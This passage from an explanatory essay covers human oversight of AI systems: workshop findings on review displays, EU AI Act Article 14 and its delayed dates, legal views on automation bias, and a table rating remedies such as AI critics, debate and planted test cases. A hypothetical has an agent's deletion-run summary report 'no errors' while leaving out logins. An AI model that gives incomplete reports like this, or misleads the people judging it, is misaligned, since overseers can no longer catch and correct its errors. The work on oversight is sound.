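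These requests are good evidence about what makes oversight bearable, which matters because bored people do it badly. But nobody tested the designs, so the requests are only weak evidence about what makes oversight accurate. For example, a reviewer who starts with the AI's least confident marks will reach its confident mistakes last, if at all. In other studies, people have preferred the less effective designs. Participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues rated the AI explanation as more useful than the whole article (4.5 compared with 4.1 out of 5), although it led them to miss far more errors. The people choosing ingredients disliked the designs that protected them best.

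Workshop participants also differed in which errors they looked for. One concentrated on answers with full marks, because errors there were efficient to find, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students who had wrongly failed and found the work satisfying. Two such overseers would correct different errors even with the same display, and no display feature would solve that.

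### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU's main rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies
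- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must also verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

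None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates will not move even if technical standards are late. An agent that only issues refunds and tidies databases would probably not count as high-risk.

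Suppose it did, and its provider built a display with a page on the system's known weaknesses, a banner about automation bias, a guide to reading the summaries, and buttons to reverse or stop a run. The overseer of the deletion run would still read "no errors" and move on, even though the display seemed to cover every item on the list. She could learn from the page that summaries sometimes leave things out, but not that this one had left out the logins, so she would have no reason to press either button.

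Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the item on automation bias as a duty only to tell people that the bias exists. In the hiring experiment, a general warning about AI errors did not improve people's choices. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading because the article requires effective oversight, and a measure that nobody has shown to work can't meet that standard. On their reading, the imaginary display might well be illegal. A summary that hides anomalies also seems hard to reconcile with the duty to enable monitoring for them.

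A court would struggle to enforce the stricter reading. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a careful person can also make it. They add that people may disagree about the right decision in matters such as fairness. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, look at how quickly someone approved each case. The article also places the duty on the provider, while the overseer's employer controls her workload and training. The employer has a separate duty to assign and support competent people, which Laux and Ruschemeier think should extend to automation bias.

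The law gives designers little help. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the draft AI Act required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, includes a similar judgement of the final Act, which has few specifications on technical design. According to the report, the oversight duties do not apply to systems intended only for a "preparatory task", and lawyers have yet to settle what that covers. A tool that condenses case files for a human decision-maker could plausibly qualify for this exemption, although it may determine most of what that person knows about a case.

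Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias, but that research is still limited for most of the remedies.

| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Links and source passages | False statements in a summary | Moderate. Passages worked about as well as the full text, but links do not reveal omissions |
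| Judging first | Automation bias | Moderate. People follow less wrong advice, but may also follow less good advice |
| AI critic with the full record | Omitted details and false statements | Weak. A model can find omissions, but a second AI told to justify answers made people miss more errors |
| Debate between AIs | One-sided accounts | Mixed. Some gains over a single adviser, and known ways to mislead the judge |
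| Planted test cases | Complacency, missed rare events and unknown miss rates | Established practice in airports, but reliance drills are still a proposal |
| Comprehension audits | Approval without understanding | None yet from real use |
| Stated doubts, gaps and disagreements | Lost uncertainty and missing checks | Weak. Hedged wording helped in one study, and experts ask for confidence scores |
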